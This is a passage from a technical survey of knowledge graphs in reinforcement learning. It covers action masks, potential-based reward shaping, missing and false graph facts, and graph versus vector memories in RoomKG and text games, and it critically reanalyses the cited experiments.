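A graph can also describe what must happen before a task is complete. *Knowledge Graph Injection for Reinforcement Learning* (Wardenga, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2023) uses MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent may have to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The paper's graph covers the cells, objects, colours and possible actions. At each step, the agent retrieves embeddings of the part of the graph around its current cell and adds them to its observation.

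The embeddings come from TransE, a method that learns a vector for each entity and relation so that true triples roughly satisfy

$$h + r \approx t$$

TransE handles relations in which many heads share one tail badly. For example, if the triples (key, has_colour, yellow) and (door, has_colour, yellow) both hold exactly, the key and the door must have the same vector, because adding the has_colour vector to either one gives the vector for yellow. In this case the flaw might be useful, because the yellow key opens the yellow door.

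On average, the agents with the graph needed about half as many training steps as a plain Q-learning network to reach the highest reward, and about a third as many in the hardest worlds. Wardenga and colleagues tuned only the baseline's settings, which favored the baseline. But they generated the graph from a complete description of the world, including things outside the agent's view, so it gave their agent both general facts about keys and doors and information about the particular maze that the baseline had to discover. Their agent may have learned faster mainly because it had this information about the maze.

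*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Ludlow, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a more general design. A person lists the important objects, tools, room types or achievements in a task, and three to six kinds of relation. A program then fills in the graph from the simulator's data or, for realistic indoor scenes, from an earlier pass through its vision system. At each step the agent merges this prior graph with a state graph. A recurrent graph encoder turns the merged graph into a fixed-length vector, which joins the other features just before the policy chooses an action.

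Because the rest of the policy stays the same, Ludlow could attach this adapter to four different networks. He tested it on a cooking game, MiniGrid, the survival game Craftax, and a search for objects in realistic homes. In some environments, the agents reached the same final reward in as few as about a third of the steps, and in others they ended with a higher reward after the same amount of training. The range of tasks and networks makes it less likely that the gains depend on one particular design. However, the gains are for the whole method, which includes a state graph and a recurrent encoder as well as the prior knowledge.

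### Rules that a person can edit

In the systems described so far, prior facts reach the policy mostly or entirely as embeddings. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, an AAAI Spring Symposium paper, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) propose keeping some of these facts outside the network. Their graph contains rules about when an action applies, constraints that the agent must never break, and preferences among the permitted actions. For example, if a company decides that a tool now requires a supervisor's approval, someone adds this constraint to the graph. From the next step, ordinary code blocks the tool until the approval arrives, and the network needs no retraining.

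This would make the agent correctable in a clear way. It would also make the agent partly predictable, since anyone who reads the constraints would know what it can't do, though not which of the remaining actions it will choose.

Preferences are harder to enforce. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest adding them to the reward or using them to rank the permitted actions. Changing the ranking takes effect immediately, but changing the reward has no effect on a trained network until it is trained further. They acknowledge that a large change in preferences may require some retraining, and that an agent may perform badly if new constraints push it into situations it rarely met before.

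A constraint also has to refer to something the agent can detect. Suppose a rule limits how hard a gripper may squeeze fragile objects, but the vision system fails to recognise a glass as fragile. The robot may then break the glass, even though the rule is in the graph for anyone to read. Khandelwal and colleagues say their guarantees require reliable links between symbols and observations. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, so it has no performance baseline and does not test its claim that the edits make behaviour easier to audit. Researchers justify the other systems in this section by faster learning or better results, though Ammanabrolu and Riedl also remark on interpretable mappings.

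### Did the facts cause the gains?

Most of the experiments compare an agent that has a graph with one that has none. If $S$ is an agent's score, the difference has two parts:

$$S_{\text{graph}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{graph}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}) + (S_{\text{shuffled}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

The shuffled agent uses the same network and trains from the start on a graph of the same size with scrambled facts. The first bracket is therefore the effect of having the right facts, and the second is the effect of everything else that came with the graph, such as extra weights and inputs. TIAGo's success rate with varying colours rose from 63% to 79%. If a shuffled version had reached 75%, only 4 of those 16 points would have depended on correct facts.

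Scrambled facts could also mislead an agent, which would make the first bracket too large. A further control that replaces the graph's output with a fixed vector would help detect this. Ludlow's adapter keeps its advantage when half the graph's nodes are missing. The remaining nodes may supply enough knowledge, or much of the advantage may come from other parts of the adapter.

Scrambling all the facts at once would not reveal which property of a graph matters. Syed (2026) points out in *The Mechanism Matters* that real graphs differ in size, completeness, correctness and relevance all at once, so a single comparison can't separate these factors. Syed varies some of them independently in MiniGrid. In Murugesan and colleagues' first paper, for example, ConceptNet helped in the kitchen, where objects had usual places, but was less useful than a correct state graph in the cooking game, where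 they didn't. Whether objects had usual places could plausibly explain the results, but the two tasks also differed in their goals, number of objects and length of training.

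## What happens when the prior graph is incomplete or wrong

A prior graph taken from a database or a set of game guides usually lacks some facts the task requires and may contain false ones. How much this matters depends on how the agent receives the facts. *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed's preprint of July 2026, tests this in MiniGrid. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on the other side, and it earns a reward only at the goal. Three facts in the graph are critical: (agent, can_pick, key), (key, opens, door) and (door, blocks, goal).

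### Three ways to supply the same facts

The mildest method adds extra numbers, called *state features*, to the agent's observation. One indicates whether the agent is carrying a key, and another whether an open door is in view. A program fills in each number only if the graph contains the matching fact.

An *action mask* removes actions before the agent chooses. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) notes that designers can write masks from domain knowledge or have a model learn them. Syed's mask comes from the graph. It covers two actions, "pick up" and "toggle" (which opens doors), and never blocks movement. It blocks action $a$ on the object $x$ in front of the agent if

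$$K_a \wedge \neg\,\text{app}_a(x)$$

Here $K_a$ is true if the graph contains any facts about which objects $a$ works on, and $\text{app}_a(x)$ is true if $x$ is one of those objects. So if the graph lists some objects the agent can pick up, the agent can't pick up any others. The rule treats a missing fact as a false one, rather like concluding that David isn't in the house because no triple mentions him.

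*Reward shaping* adds extra reward during training. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the *potential*, which scores how promising each state is. For moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Syed's potential gives 1 point for carrying the key, 2 for having an open door in view and 1 for having the goal in view, and then halves the total. Each of these terms also requires the matching fact in the graph.

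### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping rewards of this form don't change which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

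The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount:

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

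The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore also the best under the original one.

For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at the start, 1 with the key in hand, and 3 with the key in hand and the door open. An agent that gets the key, opens the door and reaches the goal in three steps receives shaping rewards of 0.9, 1.7 and −3. After discounting, they add up to 0.9 + 1.53 − 2.43 = 0. An agent that picks up the key and drops it again receives 0.9 and then −1, which also add up to 0 after discounting.

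A plain bonus for every pick-up wouldn't cancel out, so an agent could collect it indefinitely by picking up and dropping the key. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses without the potential form. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried such a bonus in MiniGrid, rewarding steps towards the goal without penalising steps away from it. None of their 20 runs learned the task, and nearly all the trained agents' test episodes contained loops.

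The proof doesn't require $\Phi$ to be sensible, so even a potential built from false facts leaves the best policy unchanged. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that such guarantees don't show that shaping helps an agent learn.

Syed also raises the possibility that the shaping could change the optimal policy, because his potential depends on what the agent can see, whereas the theorem is about full states. The derivation suggests that this is less of a problem than it sounds. If $\Phi$ takes observations instead of states, the terms still cancel in every episode, leaving only a term that depends on the first observation, which the agent receives before it acts. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use a similar argument to extend the guarantee to policies that see only part of the grid. The guarantee still does not ensure that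 a learner with a limited view will find the best policy.

### How one missing fact can make a task impossible

A mask offers no such protection. Suppose the graph contains (agent, can_pick, ball) but not (agent, can_pick, key). When the agent faces the key, $K_a$ is true for "pick up" and $\text{app}_a(\text{key})$ is false, so the mask blocks the action. The door then stays locked, so every policy gets zero reward and more training can't help.

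An empty graph would do no harm, because $K_a$ would be false and the mask would allow everything. But adding one true fact about balls to that graph would make the task impossible. With shaping, an agent whose graph lacks the fact about the key loses only a half-point bonus, and it can still discover by trial and error what the key is for.

### The shuffled-graph control

Syed trained agents on a five-by-five version of DoorKey for 120,000 steps using PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. Each condition had 30 runs with different random seeds. The score is the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns sooner and more reliably. As a control, Syed kept the number of facts the same but shuffled the graph by randomly re-pairing its heads and tails, so that (key, opens, door) might become (agent, opens, ball).

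| Method | Correct graph | Shuffled graph | Runs that solved the task with the correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 | 29 of 30 |
| Mask | 0.69 | 0.34 | 26 of 30 |

Without a graph, agents scored 0.39 and solved the task in 21 of 30 runs. Agents with state features scored 0.43, and shuffling made no clear difference to their score. The drop after shuffling was statistically significant for the mask (p = 0.0001) and shaping (p = 0.006). Syed didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but these two results would probably remain significant after a correction.

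By the earlier formula, the mask's gain of 0.30 over having no graph consists of 0.35 from having the right facts and −0.05 from everything else. The 0.35 probably overstates what correct facts contribute, because a shuffled mask can do active harm by blocking the key.

For shaping, the control is less informative than it looks. The program turns on bonuses that Syed wrote by hand when the graph contains particular facts. Shuffling will usually turn some of these bonuses off, but it can't create a bonus for doing the wrong thing. The control therefore comes close to comparing shaping with less shaping, and it doesn't rule out that extra rewards for other, less relevant events would also have helped.

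The graph made little difference in two MiniGrid tasks without keys or doors. In three harder tasks with keys and doors, agents without a graph hardly learned, scoring 0.02 or less. The mask raised these scores to between 0.21 and 0.37, and shaping raised them to between 0.14 and 0.18.

### Missing facts and false facts

In another experiment, with 15 seeds, Syed kept zero, one, two or all three of the critical facts and left the rest of the graph unchanged. In a second version, Syed falsified the remaining facts by replacing their tails at random, giving triples such as (key, opens, green). The no-graph score was again 0.39.

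| Critical facts kept | Shaping, true facts | Shaping, false facts | Mask, true facts | Mask, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The mask did better than shaping only when the graph had all three facts. With one fact missing, the mask scored slightly worse than using no graph.

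To find out why, Syed had the agent act at random and counted 2,595 moments when it either faced the key or faced the door with the key in hand. The mask never blocked the necessary action when all three facts were present, but it did so in 28.6% of these moments with two facts, 53.3% with one, and 81.6% with none. The rate was also 81.6% when all three facts were false. The faulty masks blocked fewer actions overall than the correct one, but more of the necessary ones.

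These percentages suggest that a single fact caused most of the trouble. The figures for one and two missing facts are about a third and two-thirds of 81.6%, as expected if only one of the three facts affected the blocking and the program removed facts at random. It was probably the key fact, provided that the graph still listed other things the agent could pick up. In that case, an incomplete mask leaves some runs unharmed and makes others impossible, rather than making the task gradually harder, and the average doesn't show this. With one fact kept, a third of the runs would score about 0.75 and the rest zero, for an average of 0.25, close to the 0.27 that Syed found. With two facts kept, the same reasoning predicts 0.50, but Syed found 0.34, so chance or some other effect also played a part.

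One remedy is a *soft mask*, which makes suspect actions less likely without forbidding them. It subtracts a penalty from each suspect action's score before the policy converts scores into probabilities. A penalty of 3, for instance, cuts the odds of choosing an action to about a twentieth of their original value ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$), and the agent can overcome this by learning a higher score for the action. The table shows solve rates, in percent, from ten seeds.

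| Mask | No critical facts | One | Two | Three | Three, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 30 | 45 | 100 | 0 |
| Soft | 10 | 47 | 67 | 89 | 10 |

The soft mask was more reliable when the graph was incomplete, but slower to learn and slightly less reliable when the graph was complete. It hardly helped when the graph's facts were false. A smaller penalty might have helped more in that case, but it would also give weaker guidance when the graph is right.

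Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with a different source of error. Their agent learns to recognise the facts of the current state from raw input, such as an image, and then applies preconditions supplied by a person. In a Sudoku puzzle, for example, it may write a 1 in a square only if there is no 1 in the same row or column. Syed describes learned masks like this one as a way to make hard masks less brittle. But their mask still sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero, so a wrong precondition could probably make a task impossible.

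An agent could also look for the facts it lacks. In *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025), an agent trained to answer questions from a knowledge graph searched the web more often as the graph became less complete.

### When shaping does harm

Agents with false facts scored about the same as agents with no graph, and Syed concludes from this that shaping "harmlessly ignores incorrect knowledge". However, the false facts couldn't mislead these agents, because for shaping, falsifying a fact in this experiment is nearly the same as deleting it. If (key, opens, door) becomes (key, opens, green), the agent loses the bonus for an open door but gets none for approaching green things.

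Khabibullaev and Dandekar come closer to testing a misleading potential, though without a knowledge graph. In one of their tasks, the agent must cross a line of lava through a single gap to reach the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava, with one based on the shortest safe path. They ran each condition ten times, and the agents saw a seven-by-seven area.

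| Potential | Area under the learning curve | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest safe path | 0.84 | 28.9% |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths, though its effect on the learning score was not statistically significant. The deaths increased because the potential is negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it has to be zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate rewards.

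Even a correct potential can interfere with learning. In a similar task with a wall instead of lava, where the agent saw only five by five squares, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did. The three agents got stuck in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried shifting the potential so that it penalized standing still instead of rewarding it, but two of ten runs still failed, and they do not identify the cause.

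Syed found a similar problem with a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate value for every combination of observation and action. The mask raised its score from 0.26 to 0.38, but shaping lowered it to 0.13. Syed attributes the drop to shaping rewards that are large compared with the task reward and make the updates too erratic.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a tabular Q-learner, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial values and training without shaping. If this applies to Syed's learner, shaping gave it poor starting estimates, and 120,000 steps were not enough to correct them.

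Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a potential encourages the wrong behavior. If the table starts at zero, the potential just before the goal must be lower than the reward for reaching it, so that the final step still earns a positive reward. Syed's potential can be as high as $0.5 \times (1 + 2 + 1) = 2$, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. An agent that enters the goal from a state with the maximum potential would therefore receive at most $1 - 2 = -1$.

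This explains at most part of the harm. Syed reduced the shaping to a fifth of its original size, so the potential could never exceed 0.4. The learner's average score then returned to about the level of the control, but its solve rate was still zero, compared with 53% without shaping. PPO did well with the original potential, so the effect also depends on the learner.

### A test on medical records

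Syed also tested prior graphs on treatment decisions for sepsis, using records of 16,912 intensive care stays. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. The reward was 15 if the patient survived and −15 if not. The graph came from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and contained 59 concepts and 736 relations. Syed didn't test a mask, because writing a clinically valid one would be a large project in itself.

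The graph made no detectable difference. The estimated value of the learned policy was 8.83 without a graph, 8.79 with state features and 8.87 with shaping, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.3. An earlier run with a single seed had suggested that features hurt and shaping helped, but neither effect held up over five seeds.

Syed thinks the graph may have contained too little relevant knowledge, since two of the five medical concepts that the method relied on had no relations. That is possible, although shaping still helped somewhat in DoorKey with only one or two of its three facts. Another likely reason is that the policy learned entirely from existing records, so shaping couldn't steer the agent towards useful new experiences, which is often how it helps.

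### Why the state-feature result is not a test of memory

State features are the closest of the three methods to a graph memory, because they supply the graph as part of the agent's input. Syed's simple features had little effect, but they were computed from the agent's existing observations. A feature for "carrying a key" adds no information if the observation already shows the key in the agent's hand.

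Syed therefore also tried graph encoders. An encoder with fixed random weights scored 0.48, and one trained together with the policy scored 0.585, against 0.37 with no graph. The trained encoder scored 0.39 when the graph was shuffled. The trained encoder's results suggest that correct facts help, but its advantage was not statistically significant over either no graph (p ≈ 0.14) or the shuffled graph (p ≈ 0.22). With ten seeds per condition, a true effect as large as the one observed against no graph would reach significance only about a third of the time. On a slightly larger grid, the encoder scored 0.01, no better than the control.

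Syed concludes that the weakness lies in the method of supplying the graph, not in the encoder. The evidence is too thin to settle this, and more encoder training or more seeds might change the conclusion.

Wardenga and colleagues, whose agents learned much faster with a graph, also supplied it through the observation. They ran ten seeds in each of seven MiniGrid tasks, with graphs ranging from 84 nodes for a small room with lava to 775 for a maze with blocked passages. The agent retrieved embeddings of either the entities nearest to its current cell in the embedding space or those along a random walk through the graph. Unlike Syed's features, these embeddings could carry information about parts of the grid that the agent couldn't see, which may be the main reason for the different results. Wardenga and colleagues also used a different learner, a deep Q-network, which Syed found too unstable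 on these tasks to include.

Wardenga and colleagues left the effects of graph quality and completeness for future work. Syed's experiments answer this question only in part, although he writes that they answer it directly. They show that quality matters a great deal for a mask, but with state features, the method closest to that of Wardenga and colleagues, the amount of correct knowledge made no consistent difference. Neither study tests a graph of the whole grid that puts the key in the wrong cell, which could easily send an agent the wrong way. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Syed's study or a reply to it.

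Neither study tests a graph as memory. Syed's encoder receives a graph that stays the same throughout an episode. It contains the fact that keys open doors, but not where the agent saw the key or whether it has opened the door. The encoder also passes on embeddings only for things in view, so when the agent turns away from the key, the key's embedding disappears from the policy's input. A test of memory would need a graph that the agent updates as it moves, a task in which it must return to things it saw earlier, and a comparison with an agent that uses a recurrent network as its memory.

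## Do graph memories perform better than vector memories?

RoomKG comes closer to such a test. Its agents update their memories as they move, most questions are about something out of sight, and Kim and colleagues tested graph memories and neural networks in the same house. When the memory could hold at least 32 facts, agents that applied fixed rules to a graph scored higher than the neural agents, eventually about four times as high. But the two kinds of agent also differ in how they move, how they find an answer and how much they have to learn, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from memory.

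### The scores

Each episode has 100 questions, and the score is the number of right answers. Kim and colleagues first tested memory sizes from 0 to 512 entries, with 200 training episodes and five random seeds for each setting. At 512 entries, the best symbolic agent, which uses only fixed rules, averaged 46.52, and the best neural agent, an LSTM, averaged 11.2. In the later journal version, they report 45.64 for the symbolic agent, still about four times the LSTM's average.

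Two 2026 papers by Kim and colleagues add agents that learn to manage a graph memory. In May, they reported results for a memory of 128 entries, with a network that decides which new facts to keep. In July, they reported results for 512 entries, with a network that chooses among named rules. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation over five seeds in brackets.

| Entries | Agent | Training questions | Test questions |
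|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Graph, learned keep-or-drop | 37.24 (1.71) | 38.92 (3.09) |
| 128 | Graph, store only new facts | 32.12 (1.20) | 31.96 (1.26) |
| 128 | Graph, store everything | 28.60 (1.70) | 29.68 (2.32) |
| 128 | Graph, store a random half | 21.48 (2.28) | 22.44 (3.57) |
| 128 | Transformer | 16.80 (0.75) | 11.80 (3.19) |
| 128 | LSTM | 10.20 (1.17) | 7.60 (2.33) |
| 512 | Graph, learned choice of rules | 46.72 (0.89) | 47.28 (0.98) |
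| 512 | Graph, random choice of rules | 43.36 (0.83) | 46.28 (1.46) |
| 512 | Graph, fixed rules | 44.48 (1.23) | 45.64 (1.21) |
| 512 | Transformer | 18.60 (0.49) | 11.40 (2.42) |
| 512 | LSTM | 13.20 (2.04) | 9.40 (2.58) |

The papers differ on two details. The LSTM scores 11.2 in the first paper and 9.40 in the July paper at the same memory size. The journal version and the July paper give the fixed-rule agent the same scores but different deletion rules. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the comparison.

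At memory sizes from 0 to 16 entries, the neural agents did better than the symbolic ones. A symbolic agent with no memory can answer only from what it currently observes, and with 36 objects spread over 49 rooms, the object it is asked about is in its own room about one time in 49. Even 16 entries hold only about three steps of observations. A neural agent can also store facts such as "the bed is in the bedroom" in its weights during training. Kim and colleagues attribute this lead to trial and error rather than informed reasoning. That is probably right, but facts stored in the weights are still useful when the house stays the same.

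### Why the neural agents did so badly

A larger memory made little difference to the neural agents, which suggests that poor memory was not their main problem. The Transformer scored 11.80 with 128 entries and 11.40 with 512. Over the same range, the score of the symbolic agent that stores everything rose from 29.68 to 45.64.

The neural agents also missed many questions that require no memory of the current episode. Only the order of the questions appears to differ between training and test, so the 18 static objects should be in the same rooms in both. If the questions are spread evenly over all 36 objects, an agent that learned the static objects' locations in training could answer about half the questions. A mask stops the neural agents from naming rooms they haven't yet observed, which would rule out some of these answers. Even so, scores of about 8 to 12 suggest that the agents had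 learned very little.

One likely reason is that the neural agents had too much to learn in the time available. Their networks choose an answer and a move together from 245 combinations. With 36 possible objects to ask about, there are 8,820 pairs of a question and a choice, but the 200 training episodes contain only 20,000 steps. An agent that guessed at random among all 49 rooms would earn about 400 rewards in all of training. The symbolic agents have nothing to learn because they start with a working query and search.

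The neural agents also saw less of the house. The LSTM stopped finding new rooms around step 30 and the Transformer around step 50, while the symbolic agent with annotations had visited all 49 rooms by step 70. However good its memory, an agent can't report where Sarah is if it has never met her. Kim and colleagues suggest that the neural policies settled into habits that earned some reward, such as moving back and forth among familiar rooms.

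Their vector memory is also unusual because it is a queue of embedded triples, which the network rereads at each step. The queue holds 128 entries, enough for about the last 23 steps, and older entries are dropped regardless of what the network has learned. A standard recurrent agent would carry one hidden vector through the whole episode and could, in principle, preserve an important early sighting. The RoomKG results don't show how well such an agent would do.

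The house suits the symbolic agents particularly well. Observations arrive as correct triples with fixed names, and every question has the same form as a stored fact, so the agents can look up answers without interpreting either. The same lookup would often find nothing in the text games described earlier, where the best extraction method recovered about a third of the triples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is deterministic and fully symbolic, and so less representative of noisy physical settings, and that its questions are only about where objects are.

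Finally, Kim and colleagues chose the first paper's symbolic agent from 27 combinations of rules by taking the one with the best training score. For the May comparison, they write that they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings for every baseline. Better settings might have raised the neural scores, though probably not fourfold without other changes.

### The gains from learning to manage a graph

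In July, the learned choice of rules scored 47.28 and a random choice scored 46.28. With five seeds each, the standard error of this one-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98^2}{5} + \frac{1.46^2}{5}} \approx 0.79$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.9 to 2.9. Two equally good agents with this much variation would differ by a point or more in roughly one in four comparisons. Kim and colleagues would need about 25 seeds per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference.

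On the training questions, the learned agent beat random choice by 3.36 points, a margin too large to attribute to the random seeds. The network seems to have learned something, but most of it seems to apply only to the order of questions in training. Kim and colleagues also selected models in the training environment, which may have inflated the training score.

Better rules might not have raised the scores much. In the run described earlier, the symbolic agent's memory contained 19 of the 36 objects at step 50 and 22 at step 99. If that number rose steadily between these steps, the questions were spread evenly over all objects, and the agent was always right about objects in its memory, it would answer about 13 questions correctly in the first half of the episode and 28 or 29 in the second, or about 42 in total. In the July paper, all the graph agents but one scored between 45 and 48 on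 the test, and the other scored 44.16. So they probably lost most of their missing points on objects they hadn't found yet, and better rules for answering or deleting can't help with those.

The gain at 128 entries is much more convincing. Learned keep-or-drop decisions beat the best fixed rule by 6.96 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11. The agent observed 560 facts and could store fewer than a quarter of them at once, so space was scarce. However, Kim and colleagues compared the network only with rules that store everything, store only new facts or store a random half. Another rule, based on the network's log, would be to keep every location and drop most map links. If this rule matched the network's score of about 39, the result would show that the three tested rules were poor rather than that an agent needs to learn its own.

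Both results compare one graph memory with another, so they don't directly test graphs against vectors. In May, the network scored 38.92 when it received only the new facts and 35.08 when it also received everything in long-term memory. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the stored graph helped the network decide.

The two papers also give opposite impressions of relation-aware encoders, the ones that distinguish "in" from "on":

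| Encoder | Keep-or-drop, 128 entries | Choice of rules, 512 entries |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (ignores relations) | 38.92 (3.09) | 46.04 (1.44) |
| R-GCN (uses relations) | 13.60 (3.13) | 47.00 (1.67) |
| StarE (uses relations and annotations) | 13.76 (3.03) | 47.28 (0.98) |

With this form of the keep-or-drop policy, the relation-aware encoders came last by 25 points. They did worse than storing a random half of the facts, which scored 22.44. In the second study the same encoders came first, but only by about a point, which is again within the variation across five seeds.

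The difference between the two tasks may explain this better than anything about relations. In the first task, a network that learns badly can keep Sarah's location out of memory, and no rule can then retrieve it. In the second task, the worst it can do is pick an unsuitable rule, and since picking at random scores 46.28, a poorly trained encoder lowers the score very little. Kim and colleagues conclude that encoders which preserve relations and annotations suit the decision problem better. The July scores alone only weakly support that, and the May scores are evidence against it.

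### What a matched comparison would need

To measure the effect of memory, a researcher should change only the memory and give both agents the same actions, exploration and training budget. Kim and colleagues have tested two of the four combinations of memory and movement. The table gives their test scores at 512 entries.

| Memory | A search chooses the move | A network chooses the move |
|---|---|---|
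| Graph | 45.64 | Not tested |
| Queue of embedded triples | Not tested | 11.40 |

The two agents differ in both memory and movement, so the 34-point gap mixes the two effects. An agent in the lower-left cell would help to separate them by following the symbolic agent's route, receiving the same observations, and using its network only to name a room, which would cut its options from 245 to 49. A score of 40 would mean that most of the gap was due to movement and the large action space, while a score of 15 would mean that most of it was due to the graph and its query.

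Even then, one agent would have a hand-written query and the other a learned one. A stricter test would replace the hand-written query with a graph encoder, train it to name the room as the recurrent network does, and put equal effort into tuning both networks. Reporting scores after 200 episodes and again once learning has levelled off would also help, because a design that learns slowly may still end up better.

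Each test episode should use a house with a new arrangement of objects, so that an agent can't rely on locations stored in its weights. This would hardly affect the fixed-rule agents, which learn nothing in training, but a neural agent would have to use its memory.

For a fair comparison, the two memories should also be of similar size. There are 87 things in the house and five relations, so a triple takes about 15 bits. Three annotations with values up to 100 add about 20 more. A full memory of 512 entries therefore needs roughly 18,000 bits, about as many as 560 32-bit numbers. This is only a rough guide, because networks don't use every bit of a number efficiently, but it suggests that the hidden vector should have several hundred numbers.

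### Structured memory on other tasks

Cătărău-Cotutiu, Mondragón and Alonso (2025), in *A representational framework for learning and encoding structurally enriched trajectories*, tested a graph memory called SETLE outside RoomKG. It stores whole past episodes. Each episode is a graph that links the objects in the scene, the successive states, and records of what each action did and what reward it earned. At every step the agent does the following:

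1. It encodes its last four states as one vector.
2. It finds the stored episodes whose vectors are most similar.
3. It copies the most relevant nodes from those episodes into a graph of the current situation.
4. It encodes the enlarged graph and passes the result to the policy.

The main test was CREATE, a set of physics puzzles in which the agent places tools so that a ball reaches a target. The results varied. In a task with buckets, one run with the memory reached an average reward above 1.8 early in training and then declined, while the other runs with it did about as well as agents without it. In a similar task with a basket, rewards were higher and steadier when the retrieved facts were also used in the training updates. In a pushing task, the best version added a small network to adapt the retrieved information and a penalty for repeatedly retrieving the same episodes. Cătărău-Cotutiu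 and colleagues ran each version three times, which they acknowledge is a limited number.

Their baseline trains on stored experience but can't look up past episodes when it chooses an action, so the gains are evidence that looking up episodes can help, but not that the memory should be a graph. A closer comparison would store the same episodes as plain vectors and retrieve them the same way. Cătărău-Cotutiu and colleagues did replace the layered graph with a flat one, and found that successful episodes from different tasks became harder to tell apart. A score for how cleanly they separate (1 is best) fell from 0.770 to 0.705. This test measured the embeddings and not the reward, so it doesn't show that the agent would have played worse.

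The second benchmark, MiniGrid, also tests memory less than it could here. Both the baseline and the SETLE agent work from rendered images, and MiniGrid normally renders the whole grid, in which case an agent doesn't need to remember where the key was. SETLE also identifies objects using large vision models trained on other data, while the baseline has no such models.

Ludlow's adapter, described earlier, leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, but it adds too much at once for us to tell how the form of the memory affects performance.

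### Text games with and without the graph

An older experiment meets more of these conditions than RoomKG does. In 2020, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed parts of KG-A2C and trained each resulting version on Zork1. The version without a graph kept the command templates, the actor-critic training, the guidance about valid commands, and the recurrent networks that carry hidden vectors from one step to the next.

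| Version | Graph in the state vector | Graph limits the words |
|---|---|---|
| Full KG-A2C | Yes | Yes |
| Without the mask | Yes | No |
| Without the graph encoder | No | Yes |
| No graph | No | No |

All four versions reached about 34 points out of 350, averaged over five runs. The versions that used the graph in some way learned slightly faster. Since every version has the recurrent networks, the experiment measures what a graph adds to a vector memory in this game.

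The tie at 34 points is less informative than it looks, because all the agents stopped at the same obstacle. 34 points is most of what a player can score without fighting a troll. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht also asked ten people who knew similar games, but not this one, to play it. Half of them died at the troll with around 40 points, mostly because they hadn't picked up a weapon earlier, and only two got much further, to around 70. Memory may well matter more after the troll, which none of the agents got past.

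The mask was the only component that Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed in tests on all 28 games. Their text says the full agent did better in ten games and worse in six, but their table of scores shows nine and seven, with twelve ties. If the mask made no difference, nine or more wins out of sixteen would occur about 40% of the time. The size of the effect also varied widely. The mask raised the score in Detective from 141 to 207.9 but lowered it in Sorcerer from 16.8 to 5.8. The table also gives the unmasked agent 27 points in Zork1, which doesn't fit the report that all versions reached about 34.

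KG-A2C matched or beat TDQN, an earlier agent without a graph, in 23 of the 28 games. This is weaker evidence about memory, because the two agents use different learning methods, and KG-A2C collected experience from 32 copies of each game at once while TDQN used one. In Zork1, KG-A2C scored about 34 even with its graph removed, while TDQN scored 9.9. The learning method and the extra copies could therefore account for KG-A2C's whole advantage in that game.

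The graph helped HEX-RL somewhat more in the comparison described earlier, perhaps partly because HEX-RL extracts its facts by question answering. All these scores predate current language models, so they don't indicate how well agents play text games today.

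## What a discrete graph leaves out, and graphs with numeric edges

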